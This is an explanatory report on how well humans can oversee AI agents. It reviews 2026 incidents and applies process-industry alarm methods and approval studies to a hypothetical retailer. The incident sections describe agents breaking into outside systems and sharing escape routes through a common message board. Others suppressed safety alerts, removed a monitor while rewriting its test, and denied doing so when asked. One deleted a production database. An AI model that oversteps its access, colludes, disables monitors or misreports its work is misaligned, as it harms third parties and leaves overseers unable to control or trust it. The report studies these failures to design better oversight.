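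Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, which dated from January. The company found it in August, in a set of records that the search had overlooked. According to its September assessment, Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that scan flagged, and found no further incident of similar severity.

A person watching one of these runs would have had plenty of time to intervene, since each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Before publishing the package, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to register an account, and Anthropic thinks this would probably have shown a human participant that the exercise had become real.

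A company cannot have a person read every run. The three incidents found in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If each run took ten minutes to read, one person would need about 13 working years to read them all. People can realistically review only the runs that an automated search selects, so they won't see any incidents the search misses.

Anthropic later tested which of its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that can block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

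Anthropic's own first explanation relied on similar statements. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had repeatedly referred to its surroundings as a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. An agent's account can therefore mislead reviewers even when they read it later and without time pressure.

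OpenAI's breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, also came to light through a search of old records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information.

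OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. The agency's security staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message after almost 36 hours, 84 days after the breach. Watching the inbox around the clock would have shortened the delay by only about a day and a half, which could hardly have changed the outcome.

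*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. Most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website to download hospital data. The automated grader scoring the agent's research did not consistently treat the bypass as a problem and marked some of the responses correct.

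### A warning that did not reach the responders

People at OpenAI saw early signs of the company's most serious incident and some of them took action, but the agents continued. The incident led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in an internal service that stores software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Many of these agents were supposed to work separately, but they came to use the service as a message board. On 26 May, one of them used it to reach the internet.

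An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service, and a security incident was open by the next day. The security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and had the service rebuilt, which also wiped the message board. But the people leading the response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages to each other meant. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had restored both the board and their internet access. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

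The responders had the authority to intervene and used it promptly, but they didn't have the late-May observation. With it, they would have known they were dealing with agents working together as well as a damaged service. An overseer who receives only the latest alert may treat only the symptom, so they also need earlier reports about the same agents.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and published a notice on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. According to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained.

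This incident adds a failure to the retailer's list. The list includes many copies of an agent making the same error, but these agents also shared what they had learned, so when one found a way around a safeguard, others could use it. AISI saw a smaller version of this, in which one agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. If the retailer's 30 agents can all write to one shared folder, the retailer should treat that folder as a communication channel between them.

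### A false answer to the right question

Two OpenAI agents weakened the monitoring itself, one on 3 October and the other on 6 October, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Both were doing routine engineering work.

*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes an incident in which a researcher told an agent not to post anything in the company's chat application. The agent initially decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts, and a second agent working under it agreed. The first agent then changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording findings, but nobody received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, not that it had suppressed the alerts, which an overseer needed to know.

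In the second case, the agent removed the monitor while copying part of a software system from another project, despite an existing instruction never to disable the monitor. It also replaced the test that checked for the monitor with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said no.

This user was present and asked the right question, but the evidence was weak. The answer came from the agent whose work was in doubt, and the automated test that could have shown the answer was false now gave the wrong result. A list of changed files, produced by a tool the agent could not edit, would have revealed the removal.

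No automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI rated both cases below its highest severity level, the only one that immediately alerts its security team. The company has since instructed its automated reviewer to block attempts to disable this monitoring, which protects the monitor even if no user asks for that protection. OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour.

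### An overseer with seconds to act

In an older case, the company did assign a person to watch continuously. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel was there to monitor the system and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

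The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel about 0.02 seconds before impact and braked just after it.

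Other protections were missing. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking did not work in self-driving mode, and in late 2017 Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

Nobody could have stopped the car in the 0.2 seconds after the alert, but the Board concluded that an operator who had been watching the road would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator had repeatedly looked at a mobile phone during the trip and looked up only about a second before the impact. The Board named this distraction as part of the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to address their growing complacency about the automation. Uber had relied mainly on a person's unbroken attention to prevent a fatal error, but had done little to maintain that attention.

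Afterwards, Uber put a second person back in its test cars, kept the factory braking active and removed the one-second delay. With the AI agents of 2026, people often have more time to intervene. AISI had about three days and Anthropic had many hours per run, but no one was assigned to watch. A single step can still take effect too quickly for anyone to stop it, as happened with faulty software at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike.

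Overseers also have more to monitor now than the Uber operator, who had one car to watch. A researcher quoted in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says that agents now produce so much activity that people cannot realistically monitor it without more AI. Agents can also influence their overseers' judgement, which the car could not do. In the incidents of 2026, agents denied what they had done and invented a witness.

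### The incidents compared

The table applies the same questions to each case. "Assigned overseer" means the staff of the organisation that ran the system.

| Incident | What failed | Safeguards passed or missing | Who or what noticed | Delay | Could the assigned overseer have acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AISI**, July 2026 | Agents targeted real people and a software project. | Cyber classifiers were off and internet access was open, both by choice. | An outside user and a maintainer, and separately AISI's general security alert | About three days to the alert, then about an hour to containment | Yes, but no live monitor prompted them to look. |
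| **Anthropic**, PyPI package | Claude published malicious software. | Network isolation was misconfigured and cyber safeguards were off. | PyPI's security systems, later Anthropic's search | About an hour for PyPI; Anthropic found it in July | Yes, before publication, but nobody was watching the run. |
| **Anthropic**, three other incidents | Claude broke into real organisations' systems. | As above | Anthropic's searches of old records | Up to about seven months | Yes, but nobody was watching the runs. |
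| **OpenAI**, Hugging Face | Agents shared ways out of a test environment and entered another company's servers. | They got around network isolation and regained access after a repair. | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security alert | 54 days from first internet access to OpenAI's alert | Yes, but the responders lacked an earlier observation. |
| **OpenAI**, Medicare portal | An agent retrieved non-public data. | The agent lacked the usual safeguards and got past the portal's protections. | OpenAI's search of old records | Up to 54 days, and 84 until the agency knew | Only with a live alert, which nobody received. |
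| **OpenAI**, weakened monitoring | Agents suppressed alerts or removed a monitor. | One agent ignored an instruction and rewrote a test. | OpenAI; Zorz gives no details of how | At most 17 days to public disclosure | In one case yes, with evidence other than the agent's answer. |
| **Uber**, 2018 | A car did not brake for a pedestrian. | Factory braking was off and the emergency response had a delay. | The operator | About 4.6 seconds from first detection until the operator looked up | Probably, if watching the road, but not after the alert. |

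In most of these cases, the larger delays came before anyone had a reason to look, and the person's reaction time was a small part of the problem. AISI needed about an hour once it had an alert, and Anthropic needed a day once it had started to search.

The organisations' responses fit this pattern. AISI is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Forlini reports that OpenAI has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and has extended its monitoring to all of that traffic.

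### The limits of incident evidence

Incident reports cannot establish a catch rate because most successful catches go unreported. If the retailer's engineer refuses 95 harmful commands and approves five, outsiders will hear about the five at most, and the engineer will seem to have caught nothing. The AISI case is unusual because a catch became public. OpenAI has published some figures on routine catches, but only in aggregate. According to AINews, its monitoring of internal coding agents sent roughly 1,000 conversations to human reviewers over about five months, many of them deliberate tests. That total does not show how many were real failures or how often the reviewers judged them correctly.

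A reporting system can recover some of this information if it accepts reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm. This definition would cover a malicious change that a maintainer refused. The paper treats the level of harm that makes an event reportable as one of seven design choices.

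Companies also choose what to disclose. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged a day later that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* adds that Reuters had learned the company knew about the episode for weeks and kept it quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such events.

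The number of published incidents depends on how hard a company searches and how much it publishes. Anthropic's count rose from three to four because the company looked at more records. OpenAI's 19 disclosures and Anthropic's four don't show that OpenAI's agents fail about five times as often, especially when we don't know how many comparable runs each company examined.

Some kinds of failure are also more likely to be disclosed than others. Many of the 2026 cases involve break-ins and disabled monitors, but none involve slow price drift, plausible errors or unfair choices in a shortage. These failures may be common, but they leave no stolen password or angry victim to prompt an investigation. The retailer should keep them on its list and look for them in its own records.

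A single incident also shows only one way a run could have ended. In one of Anthropic's cases, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic re-ran it from points in the record, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the good ending may have been luck. It may also have been luck that the maintainer refused the malicious code.

Outside investigators often lack the records they need to establish a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and share them with investigators on request. Without these, an investigator may not be able to tell whether an agent misunderstood its instructions, followed text an attacker had planted, or had a fault from its training.

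Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. To anyone who knows about the Hugging Face break-in, the note of 12 May looks like its beginning, but on that day it was one agent asking for a missing file. Tests of monitors on past incidents have the same bias. When OpenAI reviewed its old records, it used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's detection of the behaviour in question, so the monitor's success there is weak evidence of how well it would find something new. A fairer test would mix the original records with ordinary ones and give them to reviewers who do not know which run went wrong.

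## Deciding whether a person could catch each failure

In most of the 2026 incidents, the people responsible for an agent could have stopped it but did not know that anything was wrong. A designer can look for such gaps beforehand by taking each failure on the list and asking whether a particular person could catch it. Six conditions have to hold:

1. A sign of the failure reaches the person.
2. The person can tell it from normal behaviour.
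3. The person has evidence that the AI system did not supply.
4. There is enough time to act before the harm becomes unavoidable.
5. The person has the power to stop the action or undo it.
6. The person has a reason to use that power.

A failure gets through if any one of them is missing. AISI's staff had the power to stop the agents, but for about three days no sign reached them. The OpenAI user who asked whether an agent had removed the monitor had no evidence except the agent's answer. Uber's operator had no time left once the alert sounded.

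### How the conditions relate to earlier frameworks

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define an effective overseer by four conditions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what each possible intervention would do. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which requires attention. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. An overseer needs all four, each to a degree that depends on the setting, but the paper does not specify how much is enough.

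The later framework by Gaube and colleagues turns these conditions into preconditions for monitoring a system and for intervening. To monitor a system, people need available information and must be able to detect the relevant signs in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and the intervention must be feasible in the situation. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, also makes effectiveness depend on the four conditions.

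The six conditions break the same topic into questions a designer can answer for one failure at a time. The last column applies them to the currency error.

| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | Question for the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Epistemic access, self-control | Information availability and detection | Does the engineer's screen show which prices will change? |
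| Difference from normal | Epistemic access | Information interpretation | Does the engineer know what a coffee machine costs in Germany? |
| Independent evidence | Epistemic access | Information availability | Do the prices on the screen come from the database or from the agent's summary? |
| Time | Causal power, epistemic access | Information availability, intervention feasibility | Can the engineer finish checking before the shop displays the prices? |
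| Power | Causal power | Oversight capability, intervention feasibility | Does the stop command work, and may the engineer use it without asking anyone? |
| Reason | Fitting intentions | Oversight capability | Does refusing the command make the engineer miss a deadline? |

Neither framework lists independent evidence as a separate condition. Sterz and colleagues come close when they discuss anchoring, in which people who see a system's output first mainly notice what agrees with it. One remedy they mention is to let overseers form their own view before seeing the output. The incidents justify a separate condition because agents gave false accounts to people who were alert and asked sensible questions.

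An overseer's power can exist only on paper. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option and give the examples of a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This result concerns how people felt, so it is only weak evidence that powerless overseers also catch fewer failures.

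Overseers may also have reasons to let a failure pass. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must prevent unfair hiring decisions and invite only the best candidates, and who may think these duties conflict. People may avoid overriding a system if they have to file a report each time. At the retailer, the engineer who asked for the price conversion wants it finished, so is a poor choice of approver. Making the engineer's job more interesting would not remove that conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that a motivating job makes fitting intentions more likely, but accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

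### How the process industry credits an operator

Chemical companies have long had to decide when an operator's response to an alarm counts as a safeguard. Many use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which an industry body and several companies developed in the 1990s. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) explains that the analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often its causes occur and lowers that frequency for each layer of protection. The resulting frequency must not exceed a target.

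In Chambers's illustration, operators at a fuel depot direct a delivery to the wrong tank once in 200 deliveries. With 50 deliveries a year, a tank could overflow once every four years. If the only protection were an alarm, and the response to it failed one time in ten, a tank would overflow about once in 40 years.

The response gets that credit only if it meets certain requirements. UK regulators and industry set these out in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), after an overfilled petrol tank led to an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005. The guidance divides an alarm function into four parts: a sensor, a device that announces the alarm, an operator, and equipment that makes the process safe. The alarm function is fully independent only if none of these parts is used by another safeguard or involved in the original fault. If a tank gauge sticks,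 for example, a high-level alarm that relies on it fails too.

Buncefield's staff knew they couldn't trust their gauges. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, the staff used a tank's free space and filling rate to work out when it should be nearly full, and set an alarm clock. For the retailer, an alert based on the agent's own report is like an alarm on a faulty gauge, while a count taken directly from the database is more like the alarm clock.

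A person can also lack independence from the failure they are meant to catch. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), a paper by process-safety consultants, does not count an operator as a safeguard against an accident that the operator's own error started, because the tiredness or missing knowledge that caused the error may still be present. Similarly, if the retailer's engineer writes an ambiguous request and then approves the agent's interpretation of it, the approval is not an independent check on the ambiguity.

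When a second person checks the first person's work, the fuel storage guidance requires the analyst to explain why the checker would see what the first person missed. A checker who is told by a colleague which valve to look at can confirm that it is closed, but not that it is the right valve. An engineer who opens only the rows listed in the agent's summary has the same problem.

An alarm also needs a stated trigger and response. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former inspector at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises that a signal without a defined response should not be an alarm. Bridges and colleagues require a troubleshooting guide that covers the immediate action, how to check whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. Companies often overlook this guide. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and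 SIL Analysis*, summarises a complete response as "detect – think – do" and notes that claims often cover only detection.

"An engineer watches the log" contains neither a trigger nor a response. The retailer could write instead: "If a price changes outside the shop named in the task, stop the agent, then compare the changed rows with last night's copy."

The operator has to observe the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return. The guidance recommends estimating how long this takes in the worst case, such as with a new operator or an experienced one who has never seen this alarm. For the decision alone, Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes on a simple unit and ten on a complex one, if the alarm is unambiguous and the operator has a decision tool such as the troubleshooting guide. They give no credit for diagnosing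 a novel fault.

Finally, the company has to show that the response works. Bridges and colleagues expect it to train everyone who might have to respond, including holiday cover, and to test them in drills or validate the response in another way. Auditors then check the training and results, typically after one year and then every five years. Under the fuel storage guidance, the company can't claim credit for informal checks, even if they sometimes help, because no procedure requires them.

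### The 0.1 figure

Under LOPA, an operator's response that meets these requirements normally counts as failing one time in ten, a failure probability of 0.1. Bridges and colleagues accept that figure without further calculation only if four warning signs are all absent:

- The operator has less than 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act.
- The operator has to respond without explicit criteria and instructions.
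- A critical or emergency response involves several people.
- The operator gets no feedback on whether the response is working.

If any of these applies, the company has to calculate the probability from factors such as fatigue, training and screen design, or measure it in drills. A calculated probability above 0.1 earns no credit. A response shorter than 15 minutes needs closer examination, but it can still qualify if the company has evidence for it.

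The regulators' figure agrees with the consultants'. The fuel storage guidance sets 0.1 as the lowest failure probability for an ordinary alarm function, and allows for a higher one where operators are under time pressure. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for inspectors, uses the same threshold, requiring an alarm that is supposed to reduce risk by more than a factor of ten to meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems. HSE does not state how reliable an operator is, so the 0.1 is a limit on the credit a company may take, and the average operator could do better or worse. The former inspector behind Human Factors 101 went further and worked on the principle that safety from major hazards must not depend on a person's response to an alarm.

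Bridges and colleagues support the figure with drills at three companies. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Across 12 alarms, the operators completed all 98 drills in time. Their average times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

By the rule of three, 98 clean drills imply a failure probability of at most about 0.03. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling error rates from drills to allow for the stress of a real event, which gives 0.06, still below 0.1. However, this treats all 12 responses as equally difficult. No response had more than 12 drills and several had only five, and five clean drills are compatible with a failure probability of up to 0.45. To support a failure probability of 0.1 for one response, a company would need 29 clean drills, or 59 with the allowance for stress.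 The drills also began when the operator received the card, so they did not test whether people notice an alarm.

### A time budget for fast and slow failures

The time condition is the easiest to check with arithmetic. The designer adds up the time a person needs to detect the failure, diagnose it and act, then compares the total with the time to harm.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the agent made only a single call to the company's cloud provider. The same could happen to the retailer if its agent found a password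 for the hosting account. The filter refuses commands that delete a table, but a request to the hosting company to delete the whole storage volume is a different kind of command.

As an example of a slow failure, suppose the agent tidies 400 customer addresses a night and removes the flat number from each. The retailer keeps nightly backups for 14 days, so after two weeks it loses the last intact copy of the first addresses the agent damaged. An employee reviews address changes once a week.

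| | Deleted storage volume | Damaged addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Up to 5 minutes, until the monitor's next check | Up to 7 days, until the next review |
| **Diagnosis** | 5 minutes | 1 day |
| **Action** | 5 minutes | 1 day |
| **Total** | 15 minutes | 9 days |
| **Time to harm** | 9 seconds, until the shop goes down | 14 days, until the first clean copy expires |
| **Result** | 100 times too slow | 5 days to spare |

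Training cannot close the first gap. Even an engineer watching the log live would have had only nine seconds to understand the call and react, and stopping the agent would not have recalled a request the hosting company had already received. In another case, a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). Someone watching might have saved some of the files, but a 15-minute response would have come too late.

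A single failure can cause several harms with different deadlines. PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, which also warns that some details of the incident come from the chatbot's own account. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that the cloud provider's current documentation gives customers 48 hours to restore a deleted volume. With 48 hours, the retailer's engineer could not prevent the outage but would have plenty of time to prevent permanent loss. Similarly, the weekly review can save the damaged address data but cannot stop some parcels from going astray the next day.

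The five spare days in the second budget are a small margin. Diagnosis and action take two days, so the employee has to notice the damage by day 12, and a weekly review guarantees only one review before then. Bridges and colleagues usually want the allowed response time to be at most half of the time physically available, which would be seven days here. The retailer needs nine. Reviewing twice a week would cut detection to at most four days and the total to at most six.

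Having enough time doesn't help if the employee looks in the wrong place. If the retailer has 400,000 customers, the agent will have damaged 0.7 percent of the addresses after a week. A random sample of fifty addresses from the whole table would then have only about a 30 percent chance of including a damaged one. Fifty drawn from the agent's changes would show the fault immediately if each old address appeared next to the new one, since an address without a flat number looks normal by itself. A report that 99.3 percent of addresses are intact would give people false reassurance. Google's *Data Integrity* similarly points out that a database file can be unusable even when 99.99 percent of its data is good.

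### Whether the method transfers to AI

One objection is that alarms in a chemical plant are too unlike the output of an AI system. A misleading summary has no single level to check against a known limit, as a tank does. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers of AI often have to interpret signals that are probabilistic, drift over time or appear only in aggregate. Nobody can calculate how long a wrong summary takes to cause harm the way engineers can calculate how long a tank takes to overflow. An AI agent can also deny what it has done.

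LOPA has problems even in its own field. Chambers's 2016 presentation describes it as poorly suited to complex systems, because their parts often fail together and companies struggle to show that an operator is independent. The presentation also mentions optimistic claims about human reliability and desk-based assessments made without enough information about how operators really work.

These points count strongly against applying the 0.1 failure probability to an engineer who approves commands. Bridges and colleagues use it for practised responses to unambiguous alarms, and they exclude novel faults. The engineer receives no alarm and must work out whether there is a fault. Under the fuel storage guidance, this is a cross-check, for which no failure probabilities are given. A specialist has to justify a figure for each case, and the guidance recommends claiming no risk reduction if in doubt.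 A retailer that assumed its approver misses only one harmful command in ten would therefore break the process industry's rules. It would have to measure how often the approver catches such commands.

The requirements for earning credit transfer better, because they are mainly used to rule responses out. If an operator with a clear alarm earns no credit when the time is too short or the sensor is shared, an engineer with a vaguer sign should not earn credit under the same conditions. Software has one advantage over a plant, which is that the retailer can hold a command for as long as the engineer needs, while a tank keeps filling as the operator decides what to do.

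Some AI failures resemble the ones that plant alarms catch. A filter, for example, is either on or off, and a separate program can test it and alert a named engineer who has written instructions. For a response like that, the retailer can reasonably assume 0.1 until it has its own drill results.

### Sorting the failure classes

The retailer can apply the six conditions to each class of failure on its list, including the one added because of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents share ways around a safeguard. Suppose one engineer approves commands based on their text and looks through the log the next morning. A class is catchable if someone at the retailer already meets all six conditions. If a different display, delay or assignment would supply what is missing, the class is catchable only if the system changes. If a condition would still fail after any practical change of that kind,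 the class is not catchable.

| Failure class | What is missing today | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible but wrong output:** German prices converted twice | Sign: the command's text does not show currencies. | **Only if the system changes:** the pricing team sees old and new prices from the database. |
| **Fast irreversible action:** an email to every customer | Time: the emails go out in two minutes. | **Only if the system changes**, where the action can wait for approval. **Not catchable** where it has to be immediate. |
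| **Harm spread over many small steps:** a lamp that gets 2 percent cheaper every night | Nothing, if a buyer compares selling prices with supplier invoices every week. | **Catchable** by the buyer, but not by the engineer. |
| **Same error across many copies:** a wrong tax rate in 30 shops | Difference from normal: all the shops agree with each other. | **Only if the system changes:** one shop goes first, and an accountant checks it against the official rate. |
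| **Output that persuades its reviewer:** lost notes described as "duplicates" | Independent evidence: the engineer reads the agent's description. | **Only if the system changes:** the engineer sees the deleted notes before the description. |
| **Safeguard misconfigured or off:** a filter nobody switched back on | Sign: a disabled filter looks like a quiet day. | **Only if the system changes:** a separate program tests the filter and alerts a named engineer. |
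| **Choice that needs a value judgement:** who goes without a heater | Sign and time: the agent cancels orders before anyone knows there is a choice. | **Only if the system changes:** the agent has to refer shortages to the sales manager. |
| **Agents sharing ways around a safeguard:** notes in a common folder | Difference from normal: a harmful note looks like ordinary cooperation. | **Not catchable** reliably: the retailer should close the folder. |

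The buyer could catch the lamp failure because the buyer's evidence comes from invoices and the harm grows slowly, with the price falling about 13 percent between weekly reports. The buyer also has the authority to correct the price and a profit margin to protect. But if the buyer looks at the comparison only out of habit, the retailer should make that check a formal duty before relying on it.

The verdict on shared workarounds is the most debatable. People can notice such behaviour, as a team at OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, but this did not lead to an effective response. Gaube and colleagues also think real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents. The retailer may still ask someone to read the folder occasionally, but it should not lower its risk estimate as a result.

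A verdict also applies only to the failure described. The accountant can catch a wrong tax rate because an official rate exists to compare it with. If the 30 agents made the same mistake in translating a product description, the shops would need a reviewer for each language. If nobody has an independent source to check against, a reviewer can't catch a plausible error, however much time they have.

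The changes in the table create new work, and each verdict holds only if the person has time for it. Suppose the deleted notes, the filter alerts and the held emails all go to the same engineer. On a busy night, another alert may already be taking up the ten minutes budgeted for diagnosis and action. According to Chambers's presentation, HSE refuses credit for an operator who has other demands on their time. The retailer should therefore add up the budgets of all the alerts that could reach one person on the same night, and assign some of the alerts to someone else if the total exceeds the time that person has.

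## Measuring how often people catch failures

A person who is able to catch a failure may still miss it most of the time. The retailer's engineer may have the right screen, enough time and a working stop command, and still approve a harmful change because the previous two hundred were fine. The process industry has no standard failure rate for this kind of check, so the retailer has to measure one. In published results, people caught from about 14 percent to almost 90 percent of failures, depending heavily on what they were looking for and how often it appeared.

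### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran an experiment on people who approve an agent's commands, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

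The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval: about 12 to 16 percent). Claude Code's auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused an even smaller share of the commands that the classifier would have missed.

The testers' catch rate also fell during a session. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. An engineer at the retailer could easily reach 50 approvals in a morning. Part of the fall may have another cause, however. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command, and if it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

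The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. The testers had nothing they valued at risk, and some may have approved a deletion because they assumed that a test environment held nothing important. They might be more careful with a live shop. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The command was also clearly dangerous, whereas the retailer's double currency conversion looks like normal work. The 13.6 percent may therefore be too low for blatant commands that threaten valuable data and too high for plausible errors.

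Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment on 7 August 2026 to explain why auto mode would become the default a week later. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't check whether they resembled those used to develop the classifier. It also omits how often the testers refused harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate.

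These weaknesses probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if the testers' true rate were three times as high, it would be 41 percent, less than half the classifier's. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe, but notes that the classifier would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice would cover changes to the retailer's live price table.

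People did much better in another experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as purchases, messages and deletions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who approved each action individually refused 142 of 238 such actions, or 60 percent. In another group, a model reviewed the actions and blocked about 54 percent, so the people did at least as well as the model.

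Several differences could explain why Yan's participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants had judged eight example actions beforehand, so they knew what sort of problem to look for. They made only 18 decisions, and 39 percent of the actions were wrong, compared with a single dangerous command in Anthropic's sessions. We can't tell from these two studies how much each difference contributed, but other research has isolated the effect of how often a problem appears.

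### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 represented damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

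Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of the flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose, as an invented example, that each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious unrequested harm, and that the pipeline flags all the harmful ones. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share is 6.3 percent. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands also trigger flags, the share is 2.4 percent. The two modes would be equally harmful, but manual approval would look more than twice as bad. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or what triggered the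 flags.

Users also chose their own mode. The comparison exaggerates the advantage of auto mode if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, and understates it if they turned on auto mode for long and ambitious tasks. A fairer study would assign the modes at random and grade a random sample of all sessions.

The comparison includes real consequences, unlike the experiment, and it points in the same direction. But the retailer can't calculate a catch rate from it, because it doesn't show how many harmful commands the users refused.

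### Approvals that rise with experience

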